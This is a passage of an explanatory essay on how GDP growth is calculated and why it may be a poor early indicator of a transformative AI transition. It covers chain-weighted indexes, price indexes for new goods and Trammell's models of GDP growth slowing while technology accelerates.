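# Which indicators would show a transformative AI transition before growth statistics do

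## What GDP growth measures and why forecasters tied transformative AI to it

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. There is no direct measure of change on that scale, so people who forecast transformative AI usually use a proxy, the growth rate of real gross domestic product (GDP). Real GDP is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for price changes. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. If it started growing by 20% or 30% a year, few people would doubt that a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was under way.

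Slow GDP growth is much weaker evidence against an AI transition than fast growth is for one. Growth statistics handle newly invented goods badly, and AI could well bring many of them. A transition could therefore be under way, or over, while GDP keeps growing at 2% or 3%. Earlier signs might come from corrected prices, the AI industry's own output, what consumers would pay for AI, death rates, the pace of research, or the share of work tasks that machines do. Whether any of these is a better indicator than GDP depends on how GDP growth is calculated, and the method is odder than most people who quote the figure realise.

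### From spending to growth

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, gets its source data mostly in dollars rather than units, as its *Estimating Methods* explains. To estimate the quantity of a category of goods or services, it divides spending on that category by a price index called the deflator. If people spend $14 on something and its price index is 112, against 100 in the reference year, the quantity is 14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50 in reference-year prices. If a chatbot becomes twice as useful at the same subscription price, but the index and total spending don't change, the measured quantity of chatbot services stays flat.

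Then the statisticians have to combine goods that have no common unit. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the rule for consumption as an average of the goods' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending:

*g* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*g*ₙ

Here *g*₁ is the growth in the quantity of good 1, and *s*₁ is the fraction of all spending that goes to it. If a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity rises 1%, it adds 0.2% to the total.

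Statistics Canada publishes a toy economy with two goods, cheese and wine. Dividing its spending figures by its prices gives these quantities:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 100 kg at 15 | 105 kg at 16 | 112 kg at 20 |
| Wine | 25 litres at 22 | 30 litres at 20 | 50 litres at 12 |

Total spending rose 11.2% between the first two quarters, from 2,050 to 2,280, partly because the price of cheese went up. The quantity of cheese grew 5% and the quantity of wine 20%. Weighting these by each good's share of first-quarter spending, 73.2% for cheese and 26.8% for wine, gives real growth of 0.732 × 5% + 0.268 × 20%, or 9.0%.

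Valuing both quarters at second-quarter prices instead of first-quarter prices gives 8.6%, because wine has become cheaper and its growth counts for less. To avoid favoring either quarter's prices, BEA uses the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two results, which here is 8.8%.

A gap of two tenths of a point hardly matters, but over longer periods the choice of prices matters a lot. Between quarter 1 and quarter 4, the toy economy grew 35.6% at quarter 1 prices and 23.5% at quarter 4 prices. Chain-weighting avoids choosing either quarter's prices. It computes growth for each short step, using weights from the two neighbouring periods, and multiplies the growth factors together, which gives total growth of 29.1%.

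Before 1996, BEA calculated real GDP using the prices of a single base year. In *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, Landefeld and Parker explain that this overstated growth in the years after the base year, because the goods whose output grows fastest tend to be the ones getting relatively cheaper, and old prices give them too much weight. Each change of base year also rewrote past growth rates. Going back to fixed weights would not make GDP a better detector of transformative AI. Trammell gives the example of an ocean turned into orange juice. Valued at last year's juice prices, output would explode, but people on the beach would only have gained free juice.

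Chain-weighting has a consequence that matters for any growth threshold. Suppose AI services take 5% of spending in two successive years, their quantity rises sevenfold in between, and nothing else changes in quantity. First-year weights put growth at 30%. Second-year weights put it at 4.5%, and the Fisher index at 16.5%. Split the same year into four equal steps, chain them, and growth comes to 10.6%. A spectacular boom in a small slice of spending does not get GDP anywhere near 30%. (A good that did not exist in the earlier period is worse still, since it has no earlier price or share to put into the formula, and statisticians need special corrections for it.)

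### Definitions with and without GDP

The idea of transformative AI started out as a comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, not as a claim about GDP. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the AI risk work at Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving), gave two definitions in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The loose one is AI that brings about a transition comparable to those revolutions, or bigger. The detailed one can be met in three ways. First, AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. Second, they could perform, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016. Third, an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could become the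 main driver of the transition.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI doesn't mention output or growth, and two of the three ways AI can meet it depend on what AI *can* do, whether or not anyone is using it. Karnofsky admits that this makes the definition vague, and that even the detailed version leaves plenty of room for judgment.

Counting automated tasks is a difficult alternative because the set of tasks people do changes as machines take some of them over, as Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) note in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did for work in 1800. Karnofsky's phrase about tasks as they stood in 2016 fixes the set, but slow, ordinary mechanisation would then eventually meet the threshold too.

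The number came from Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra defined transformative AI in nearly the same words as Karnofsky, as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Cotra measured that impact by the growth of gross world product, the GDP of the whole world, which rose about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850. Another tenfold acceleration would bring today's growth to 20% to 30% a year, enough to double the world economy within about four years.

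Under Cotra's definition, the software must be able to cause this acceleration if people used it everywhere it would be profitable, a condition that people tend to leave out. The definition therefore depends on hypothetical GDP growth, which may never occur. Read strictly, it could include software that regulators or cautious managers kept out of most of the economy, in which case measured GDP would show little acceleration.

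Forecasters tied transformative AI more closely to growth because growth gave them a way to check their estimates. Cotra's estimates were high, about 50% for transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether economics gave grounds to dismiss them. Strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century, but only if transformative AI implies a growth explosion, which the definition had built in.

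Davidson defined "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product and found it plausible by 2100 but far from certain. Growth also appealed to forecasters because arguments from long-run trends need figures for every era, and no other measure of the economy goes back as far as output. On the estimates Davidson used, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. A naive extrapolation of that pattern puts 30% growth decades away. The evidence against such an acceleration is that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years.

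Davidson's 30% threshold defines explosive growth, not transformative AI, but the two terms are now often used interchangeably. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightened the definition by requiring real gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds from crashes, which can exceed 30% without a technological revolution. If output falls from 100 to 70 and then recovers to 95 in a year, it has grown 36% but is still below its earlier peak.

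Economists have tended to prefer productivity to output as the measure. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI by growth in total factor productivity (TFP) of at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. TFP growth, which RAND calls the residual, is the part of output growth left over after counting the growth in labour and capital. The multiple is lower than Cotra's ten, and using TFP filters out growth that comes purely from building more machines. But TFP is calculated from real output, so errors in measuring real output carry over to it. The first cause of faster growth on the three economists' list is a radically new set of goods and services, which is what the output figures measure worst.

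### Three reasons for a quiet GDP

Suppose AI really is transformative and GDP growth does not move. There are three quite different explanations.

AI's effects may not have spread through the economy yet, in which case GDP would show them later. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, point to managers who are slow to redesign workflows, and to physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption as bottlenecks on new inventions. One forecast summarised in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) is based on a historical pattern in which productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, once about half of businesses have adopted it.

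Alternatively, AI's effects may have already arrived without showing up in the statistics. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, give the example of ChatGPT, which in May 2025 had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Household consumption figures leave out the value that the other 96% or so of users got from it. Statistics can also miss changes in how firms organize production. If statisticians had tabulated the economy's inputs and outputs when steam engines arrived, they would have recorded more engines and more cotton but not the rise of the factory system. Better data could in principle fix both problems.

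Real GDP growth might also not reflect the transition even with perfect data and more time. Trammell argues that because growth is a spending-weighted average, new goods that people love can pull it down if their quantities grow slowly. Higher real GDP would reliably mean that people were better off only if everyone shared the same tastes and divided their budgets in the same proportions however rich they became.

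Normal GDP growth could mean that AI is not transformative, or that a transition has begun but has not yet raised measured growth. GDP alone cannot distinguish these cases, which is the main reason to look for other indicators.

### Four tests for an indicator

Davidson defines his threshold in terms of GDP growth, so GDP growth tracks it by definition. GDP growth tracks Karnofsky's idea, a transition as big as the Industrial Revolution, only if such a transition always produces fast measured growth. That assumption is disputed. Substitutes for GDP growth have a similar problem because people want them to measure different things. Someone worried about how well off people are needs a different number from someone worried about how fast the world will seem to change, and Trammell doubts that any one number could meet both needs.

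*How early does it move?* An indicator is most useful if it moves before the outcome it signals. This test conflicts with the previous one. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors lists indicators running from inputs, such as computing power and energy, through AI's abilities, to output and wages. The inputs move first, but they are also furthest from what people ultimately care about, because a company can buy a lot of chips and get little out of them.

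GDP growth can give a false signal of transformative AI, for example when an economy is recovering from a crash. Economists now face a milder version of this problem with US productivity growth, which has risen from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. The Economic Innovation Group (2026) points out that the acceleration began while AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and that its start coincided with a burst of job switching and new businesses as the pandemic eased. AI may be contributing by now, and this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts, but the rise alone does not identify its cause.

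Whether a third party can look up a measure on a fixed date matters most to people who have to settle forecasting questions. Cotra's condition about profitable use everywhere fails this test because nobody can look up what growth would have been. Official GDP figures can be looked up, but they change. BEA estimates the latest quarters partly by extrapolating from less complete data, and since 2018 its annual updates have typically opened the previous five years of figures to revision. A question about growth in a given year therefore has to name which release counts, or two honest readers could settle it differently.

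## Price indexes for goods that did not exist before

A price index compares what something costs now with what it cost before, but a new product has no earlier price. Statistical agencies wait until they have two prices for it and then track it like everything else, so the index never includes what people gained from being able to buy it at all.

Economists have had a theory of how to include the gain from new goods in a price index since 1940. An index corrected this way might be a good early indicator of an AI transition, because it would count the new goods that growth statistics miss. Whether it could work depends on how reliably and how soon economists can estimate the correction.

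### How a new product gets into the index

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the US consumer price index (CPI) by repeatedly pricing the same sample of goods and services. When an item is no longer sold, the BLS picks a similar one. If the replacement is better or worse, a "hedonic" adjustment can remove the part of the price difference that reflects quality. This makes sense for a new model of an existing product, but not for a product that has no predecessor.

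New products usually enter the consumer price index only when the BLS renews its sample. It replaces part of the sample every six months and all of it over four years, as Matsumoto and Stockburger (2025) explain in *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes*. New varieties of familiar goods, such as electric bicycles, enter the index this way. Smartwatches were harder to place because they did not fit neatly into any existing category.

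When statisticians add a new product, they link it to the index so that its arrival doesn't change the index level. If the index is at 112 in the month a $300 smartwatch joins the sample, it stays at 112 however useful the watch is. If the watch costs $285 the next month, that 5% fall enters the index in proportion to the share of spending that goes to such watches.

The first thing this procedure misses is any price change between a product's launch and the month it joins the sample. *New Goods and New Outlets* (National Research Council, 2002), part of a review of the CPI, gives the example of the video recorder. Americans bought about 400,000 of them in 1978, at an average price of more than $1,200. The BLS added them to the CPI in 1987, when sales had reached almost 12 million a year and the average price was below $500, so the CPI missed a price fall of about 60%.

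Quicker sampling would have caught most of that fall, but it would still have missed the gain from the launch itself. Even if the BLS had started pricing video recorders in the first month they were sold, it would have had no earlier price to compare.

### A price that nobody ever charged

In 1940 the British economist John Hicks proposed using a hypothetical price for the period before a new good went on sale. This reservation price is the lowest price at which nobody would buy the good. People bought none of it before the launch, just as they would have bought none at the reservation price, so statisticians can treat the launch as a price cut from the reservation price to the actual price.

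Suppose a gadget goes on sale at 20, people buy 8 of them for a total of 160, and nobody would have bought one at 100. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 100, and the least keen barely more than 20. If demand falls in a straight line between those two prices, the consumer surplus is a triangle with a height of 80 and a base of 8, so its area is 320. Buyers gained twice as much as they spent, and none of that gain appears in the statistics.

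Suppose also that these buyers spend 1,600 in total and that no other price has changed. The ordinary index shows no inflation. On Hicks's method, this year's purchases cost 1,600 but would have cost 1,440 + 8 × 100, or 2,240, at last year's prices, so prices fell by 29%. Last year's purchases included no gadgets, so their cost has not changed. A Fisher index, which combines the two results, falls by about 15%. The triangle implies a similar fall, because without the gadget people would need about 1,920 to be as well off as they are now with 1,600.

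The calculation depends on the figure of 100, a price no shop has ever charged. To get it, an economist has to estimate how sales respond to price at the prices where the product has sold, then extend the demand curve to the price where sales would fall to zero.

In 1994 Robert Feenstra found a way to value new goods without estimating a reservation price. He assumed that buyers have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), σ, which means that if the price of one good rises 1% relative to another, they buy σ% less of it relative to the other. Under this assumption, some people would buy the good at any price, so the reservation price is infinite. The surplus is still finite as long as σ is above 1, because sales shrink faster than the price rises. For a single new good, the surplus is roughly spending on the good divided by σ − 1.

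The full correction needs only σ and some spending shares:

true price change = price change of continuing goods × (λ₁ ÷ λ₀)^(1/(σ − 1))

Here λ₁ is the share of today's spending that goes to goods also sold in the earlier period, and λ₀ is the share of the earlier period's spending that went to goods still sold today. If new goods take 10% of today's spending and no goods have disappeared, λ₁ is 0.9 and λ₀ is 1. If goods that have since disappeared took 10% of the earlier period's spending, λ₀ would also be 0.9, and the effects of new and disappearing goods would cancel out.

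The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how large a correction the price index needs when new goods take 10% of spending. New goods that are close substitutes for old ones can win that share with a slight advantage, while poor substitutes must be worth a lot to people to win it. With σ at 3, the correction factor is the square root of 0.9, so an uncorrected index is about 5% too high. With σ at 6, it is about 2% too high.

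A more cautious method avoids the infinite reservation price by drawing a straight line from the price and quantity actually observed, with the slope that demand has at that point. Diewert and Feenstra (2019), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, compare the two methods for a new good that takes 10% of spending:

| Elasticity (σ) | Overstatement, Feenstra's formula | Overstatement, straight line |
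|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

For the same elasticity, a straight-line demand curve always gives less than half the gain that a CES curve does. In practice the gap can be wider. Diewert and Feenstra used checkout data on frozen juice from one grocery store to estimate the gain from new juices with two defensible methods, CES preferences and a more flexible quadratic function. The CES gain was more than five times as large, mostly because the flexible function implied that demand for the new juices was at least twice as sensitive to price.

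### Light, cereal and restaurants

The most dramatic estimate does not use demand curves. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1996) priced light itself rather than the things that produce it. A wood fire, a candle and a bulb all produce lumens, so Nordhaus could follow the cost of the same service back to Babylonian times. By Nordhaus's figures, quoted in Human Progress' popular article *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, 1,000 lumen-hours cost about 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours in 1992. Some of that fall reflects rising wages, but wages do not affect the comparison with conventional price indexes, which overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 from the start of the nineteenth century.

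That error averages just under 4% a year over about 190 years. It applies only to lighting, which is unusually easy to measure because every lamp's output can be counted in the same physical unit. Nordhaus's method also cannot value a service with no predecessor. The lighting result shows how far a price index can drift when it follows products instead of what people use them for, but not how large the drift is for the economy as a whole.

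At the other extreme, Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, studied a new product that hardly seemed new. General Mills launched Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios in 1989, when it already sold plain and Honey-Nut Cheerios. Hausman used 137 weeks of supermarket checkout data from seven US metropolitan areas. His demand model had three levels: how much cereal people buy, how they divide it among adult, children's and family cereals, and which brand they choose within each group.

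The estimated reservation price was $7.14 a pound, against an average price of $3.48, with a standard error of $1.33. The surplus came to $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents for each American. Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of cereal consumption. Hausman estimated that if they were all worth as much to buyers as this one, leaving them out would make the price index for cereal about 25% too high. He then allowed for the chance that General Mills would use its new brand to charge more for its other Cheerios, which cut the surplus to $66.8 million and the overstatement to about 20%.

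In a comment printed with the chapter, Timothy Bresnahan questioned Hausman's method. Measuring how buyers respond to price requires price changes caused by something other than demand. Hausman used prices in other cities, reasoning that if a brand's price moves in Boston and Chicago at once, the cause must be its costs. But a national advertising campaign or a craze would also move prices everywhere at once, and would raise sales too. The estimated demand curve would then be too steep, making buyers look less sensitive to price than they are and the surplus look larger than it is.

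This objection is serious, and it also applies to the straight-line lower bound that Hausman calculated, because that line starts from the same estimated slope. The lower bound still put the reservation price about 65% above the shelf price. Bresnahan also objected to the allowance for General Mills's pricing power. Hausman had held the prices of Kellogg and the other rivals fixed, when a new competitor would normally push them down. If that is right, buyers gained more from the launch than Hausman's lower figure suggests, so Bresnahan's two objections imply errors in opposite directions.

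The National Research Council's panel advised the BLS not to put reservation prices into the CPI, mainly for practical reasons. The estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of demand at prices no one has observed, and a monthly statistic needs a method that others can repeat. Several members also objected in principle, because they thought it a misuse of language to say that the arrival of mobile phones or the contraceptive pill had lowered the price level. The panel favored developing a separate, experimental cost-of-living index.

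Pricing products one at a time, as Hausman did, would never cover a whole economy. Feenstra's formula can, if there is a way to tell continuing products from new ones. In a 2010 study, Christian Broda and David Weinstein counted a product as continuing if its barcode had sales in both periods, and inferred the error in measured inflation from the change in continuing products' share of spending. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, point out two limits. The method treats every quality improvement as missed, although statisticians catch some. The data were also mostly for food and other nondurable goods, which turn over slowly. About 1.2% of food items leave the market each month, compared with about 6.2% of durable goods.

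Aghion and colleagues looked at one error, which arises when a better product from a different company replaces an old one. Statisticians usually have no good way to compare the two, so they assume the old product's price changed by the average for surviving products. Suppose 80% of products stay the same and rise 4% in price. Another 10% are better versions from the same makers, and their quality-adjusted prices fall 6%. In the last 10%, rivals' products replace the old ones, again with a 6% fall. True inflation is 2%, but leaving out the last group gives 2.9%. If spending grows 4%, true growth is 2%, but the official figure is 1.1%.

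To estimate this error for the United States, they used census records of nearly all private nonfarm workplaces from 1983 to 2013. They assumed that new products come from new workplaces, so they treated a shrinking share of jobs at existing workplaces as a sign of missed growth. They estimated the missed growth at 0.54 percentage points a year, on top of official productivity growth of 1.87 percent.

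Raising or lowering σ − 1 by a quarter changes the result to 0.43 or 0.72, respectively. A bigger concern is which industries the missing growth came from. Hotels and restaurants accounted for 0.18 points and retail for 0.15, while manufacturing contributed 0.01. Much of this may be national chains opening branches, which could benefit customers but is hardly a sign of rapid technological change. A software company that launched a revolutionary product from an office it had occupied for years would add nothing to the estimate, and would lower it if the launch led the company to hire.

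### Did the error grow?

A price index error that lowers measured growth by the same amount every year does not hide an acceleration, so the error would have to get larger to hide an AI transition.

US productivity growth slowed sharply after about 2005, just as smartphones and free online services were spreading. Economists debated whether growth had continued but the statistics had stopped capturing it. In 2016 Chad Syverson, and separately David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf, concluded that understated growth in information and communication technology could not account for the slowdown.

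Aghion and colleagues found the same for the economy as a whole. Official productivity growth fell by 1.70 points, from 2.68% a year in 1996–2005 to 0.98% in 2006–2013. The growth that official statistics missed rose from 0.48 to 0.65 points a year, an increase equal to only a tenth of that drop. In the information sector, missed growth rose from 0.90 to 1.90 points a year, but the sector employed so few people that its contribution to the total rose only from 0.02 to 0.04 points.

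Together, these studies make a hidden boom after 2005 unlikely. They are weaker evidence about free services, which have no share of spending, so a formula based on market shares misses them (researchers can instead survey people about what such services are worth to them). The information sector, the case most relevant to AI, shows that a large and growing error in one industry can leave the total almost unchanged for years, so anyone hoping to detect a transition this way should look at industries separately.

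### Would a corrected index come early enough?

On current evidence, price indexes for new goods would probably not show a transformative AI transition before growth statistics do. The ordinary CPI is slow to include new products. Matsumoto and Stockburger note that its spending weights are two years old when the BLS first uses them. A chained version uses up-to-date weights, but its final figures come out 11 to 13 months after the month they describe.

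The correction for new goods is slower still, because new products take time to find buyers. Aghion and colleagues measured the market share of new workplaces five years after they first appeared and estimated missing growth at 0.54 points a year. When they measured it immediately, the estimate was 0.23 points, less than half as much. Hicks's method also gives a new good a price in years before it existed. As the National Research Council points out, each new product would then mean restating all the past values of the index. That would make it awkward to settle a forecasting question on a fixed date.

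Checkout data could make these indexes available sooner, and Diewert and Feenstra think statistical agencies could produce the CES version in practice. But barcodes cover what people buy in shops, and many AI services go to businesses. Statistical agencies do not currently collect data on which AI services firms buy, according to Coyle and Poquiz. Measuring the prices of those services is a separate problem. The CES version also requires an elasticity, which economists estimate from a history of changing prices and sales that a product released last month does not have.

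Feenstra's formula also shows how much spending would have to shift to new goods before the correction became large. For new goods to account for 20 percentage points of unmeasured growth in a single year, their share of all spending would have to rise from zero to 31% within that year if σ were 3, and to 60% if σ were 6. Video recorders, a very successful product, took about 0.1% of consumer spending in 1987. Only goods with very poor substitutes could produce such a large correction from a small share of spending. If σ were 1.5, a 9% share would be enough, but that is also the range where a small error in σ changes the answer most.

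A corrected index is therefore better suited to checking, some years later, whether GDP missed a rise in growth. Even that check would be incomplete. Trammell regards the missing value of new goods as a measurement problem, but argues that growth could slow as technology speeds up even if every price index were right.

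## Why GDP growth can fall while technology accelerates

Even with perfect price indexes, real GDP growth could fall as technology accelerates, because new technology changes what people spend money on, and so which goods count most toward growth. The economist Philip Trammell has built several small models of how this could happen.

### Fourteen fast years, then 1.5%

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, imagines an economy with a fixed population that ends up with two goods. Everyone has the same tastes. Someone who consumes *x*₁ of good 1 and *x*₂ of good 2 gets a utility (a number that is higher for combinations people prefer) of

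*U* = log(*x*₁) + *x*₂

The marginal utility of good 1 is proportional to 1/*x*₁, so it falls as people have more of it, while the marginal utility of good 2 is constant.

At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows 2% a year, so GDP does too. In the year when output reaches 1 unit per person, a breakthrough lets machines do all the work of making good 1, and also makes good 2 possible. Good 2 costs the same to make. For the next 14 years productivity in both goods grows at 30% a year, compounded continuously, so *t* years after the breakthrough people can have any combination that satisfies

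*x*₁ + *x*₂ = *e*^(0.3*t*)

Nobody wants more than 1 unit of good 1, because beyond that point good 2 adds more utility for the same money. All the extra capacity therefore goes into good 2. After 14 years each person consumes 1 unit of good 1 and about 66 of good 2, so good 2 makes up about 98.5% of spending. GDP grows at 30% throughout. Five years in, good 2 makes up 78% of spending and its quantity is growing at 38.6%, so it contributes all 30 points of GDP growth.

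Then productivity in good 1 starts to double every year, and productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its price and the value of a little more of it both halve, so people keep spending 1/67 of their budget on it. GDP growth is now 100% ÷ 67, or 1.5% a year.

If good 2 had never appeared, GDP growth would have been 2%, then 30%, then 100%. With GDP set to 1 in the year of the breakthrough, ten years after the slowdown it is about 77 with good 2 and would have been about 68,000 without it. But people are far better off with good 2. To be as well off as they are in year 14 with good 1 alone, each person would need more than 10²⁸ units of it, and the economy can make only 67.

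The fall in GDP growth does not come from consumer surplus that price indexes miss. Trammell set the starting price of good 2 at its reservation price, so the first buyers gain nothing that the statistics leave out, and Hicks's correction would be zero.

Technology has still accelerated after year 14, even though progress has stopped in the good that takes nearly all the spending. The economy could at any moment go back to making only good 1, and it would then produce exactly as much as the economy that never had good 2. It can do everything the "faster-growing" economy can do, and it can also make good 2.

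GDP would still show the transition in this example. Continuous growth at 30% comes to 35% over a full year, so the economy would pass a 30% threshold in each of the 14 years, though a forecasting question that asked only about year 20 would give the wrong answer. But the example does show that we can't safely infer slow technological progress from slow growth.

### Tastes that GDP would measure correctly

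None of this can happen if everyone's tastes are the same, never change, and are homothetic, which is the technical term for splitting a budget in the same proportions at any income. A utility function *U* that doubles whenever every quantity doubles can describe such tastes. Buyers adjust their purchases until relative prices match what a little more of each good adds to *U*. Writing *U*ᵢ for that addition, good *i*'s share of spending is *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ÷ *U*, and the growth formula becomes

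*g* = Σ *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ = Σ (*U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ÷ *U*) *g*ᵢ = the growth rate of *U*

So GDP rises exactly when people are better off. Since *U* depends only on what people consume now, the order in which the goods arrived makes no difference.

Much of the case for explosive growth rests on the assumption that GDP tracks utility. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses a specification in which it does so perfectly, so a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other. The review takes seriously the objection that people may always prefer some things to be made or done by humans, but still concludes that AI would raise GDP a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. It also accepts that AI could threaten people militarily, or physically reshape the world, while such preferences held GDP down.

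Nobody's tastes are actually homothetic. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. The departure from homotheticity that matters most for GDP is that there is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from any one good. Suppose *c* units of a good give a utility of *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). One unit gives a utility of 0.5 and nine units give 0.9, but utility stays below 1 however many units someone consumes.

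With tastes like these, people rank the same choices differently as they get richer. One unit of food is better than a tenth of a unit each of food and music, with a utility of 0.50 against 0.18. When every quantity is 100 times larger, the ranking reverses. A hundred units of food give 0.99, while ten units each of food and music give 1.82. As people get richer, they therefore spend a larger share of their money on whatever they don't yet have much of.

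### Food and string quartets

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use bounded utility of this kind in an example with food and string quartets. The food supply grows 5% a year. At some point people invent string quartets, whose supply grows only 1% a year. Here is how growth changes if both goods give a utility of *c* ÷ (1 + *c*) and the clock starts when people have 1 unit of each:

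| Year | Food | Quartets | Quartets' share of spending | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 58% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 76% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 2.7 | 96% | 1.1% |

GDP grows 5% a year when food is the only good, but growth falls toward 1% when the economy also includes music, whose output grows more slowly. Food becomes so plentiful that a little more is worth almost nothing, so nearly all spending moves to music. Over the century GDP rises about sevenfold, compared with more than 130-fold in the food-only economy, even though people have just as much food and also have music.

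Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, can lower GDP growth even while technology accelerates. When productivity rises faster in some industries than in others, the products of the slower industries become relatively expensive. If people still want those products, the slower industries take up a growing share of total spending and pull down average growth. The classic example is live music, since a quartet needs four players however much technology improves elsewhere.

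Suppose the quartets in the example vanish after the hundred years, leaving people with 131 times as much food as at the start and nothing else. Quartets were 96% of spending when they disappeared, so GDP collapses. Measured from when there was only food, through the arrival of quartets, the century of growth and the loss, real GDP ends at about 0.08 of its starting value. An economy that never had quartets would begin and end with the same goods, but its real GDP would end at 131 times its starting value.

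Measured GDP growth between two years can depend on the path the economy took, as well as on where it started and ended. Index-number specialists have long known about this problem, which economists call path dependence. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell describes two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again, atom for atom, in 2025. In one of them, the iPhone arrives in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Trammell says that unless tastes are homothetic, shared and unchanging, any growth figure could result from some path between the same two endpoints, even with perfect measurement.

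Any growth figure is mathematically possible, but real histories may differ much less. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) finds that national statistics would put growth at anywhere from 2% to 3.5% a year for three hypothetical countries with the same starting point and the same end point. Over fifty years, that gap would make one country's economy look about twice as large as another's.

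### Why the historical record does not settle it

One objection is that GDP has tracked living standards fairly well. People live better in rich countries than in poor ones, in booms than in slumps, and today than in 1900.

Trammell accepts that GDP and welfare are correlated across countries, in short-run fluctuations and over centuries, but argues that this doesn't show that futures with faster GDP growth are better. Suppose food output grows 5% a year, string quartets 2.5%, haircuts 1.67%, and so on, with each later invention growing more slowly than the ones before. If people invent the first *n* goods, long-run GDP growth is 5 ÷ *n* percent. Every extra invention makes people better off and lowers GDP growth, so across possible futures, higher welfare always goes with slower GDP growth. The three correlations still hold in this example, because at any date countries with higher GDP can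 afford more of the goods that exist, bad harvests lower both GDP and welfare, and both rise over the centuries.

GDP is therefore reliable for comparing France with Chad, but it may not be reliable for comparing two possible versions of 2046, as forecasters of transformative AI do.

Many new goods, such as semiconductors, have grown quickly, so the example needs a reason why inventing more products would slow growth. Trammell gives two. Researchers have to spread themselves over more products, so each one improves more slowly. And where producers learn mainly by producing, a new good made in small numbers may improve more slowly than an established one. Neither reason means that new goods must grow slowly, and in the 2025 discussion of the two-good model, Trammell says that fast-growing new goods could just as well raise GDP growth.

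### A singularity in every good

Unlike the examples so far, the model Trammell published in August 2026 contains nothing that grows slowly. It has an endless range of goods, numbered continuously from zero, and a person's utility is the sum over all goods of 1 − *e*^(−*x*), where *x* is the quantity consumed. No good can contribute more than 1 to utility.

Productivity in good number *n* at time *t* is 1 ÷ (*n* − *t*). It grows faster and faster and becomes infinite at *t* = *n*, after which the good is free and people have as much as they want. Then the next good does the same. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open the *Canterbury Tales* in as many browser tabs as they like, so people spend almost nothing on copying it. They spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

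Set each person's budget at ¼, in the model's units. Let *i* be a good's distance ahead of the free ones, so *i* = *n* − *t*. People then buy −log(*i*) of each good with *i* below 1 and none of the goods further off, which are still too expensive. A few points along the list look like this:

| Distance from free (*i*) | Productivity | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
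| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% |

The weight is the density of spending at that point on the list, and multiplying it by the growth rate gives 400% in every row. Output of a good that is about to become free grows explosively, but people spend hardly any money on it. GDP growth across the whole list is therefore 400% this year and every year after, even though the output of every good eventually explodes.

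The 400% figure means little because the model's unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit were 200 years, growth would be 2% a year. The important result is that the rate is constant. Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this explains why growth in the leading economies has been so steady since extra output stopped going mainly into population growth. Spending on particular kinds of goods has tended to rise as they became cheaper, then fall once people had nearly enough of them.

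The model also implies that GDP growth would rise if AI only sped up the history that would have happened anyway. If the entire sequence ran ten times as fast, with every good becoming free ten times sooner, GDP growth would rise tenfold.

### Steady growth from a steady trickle

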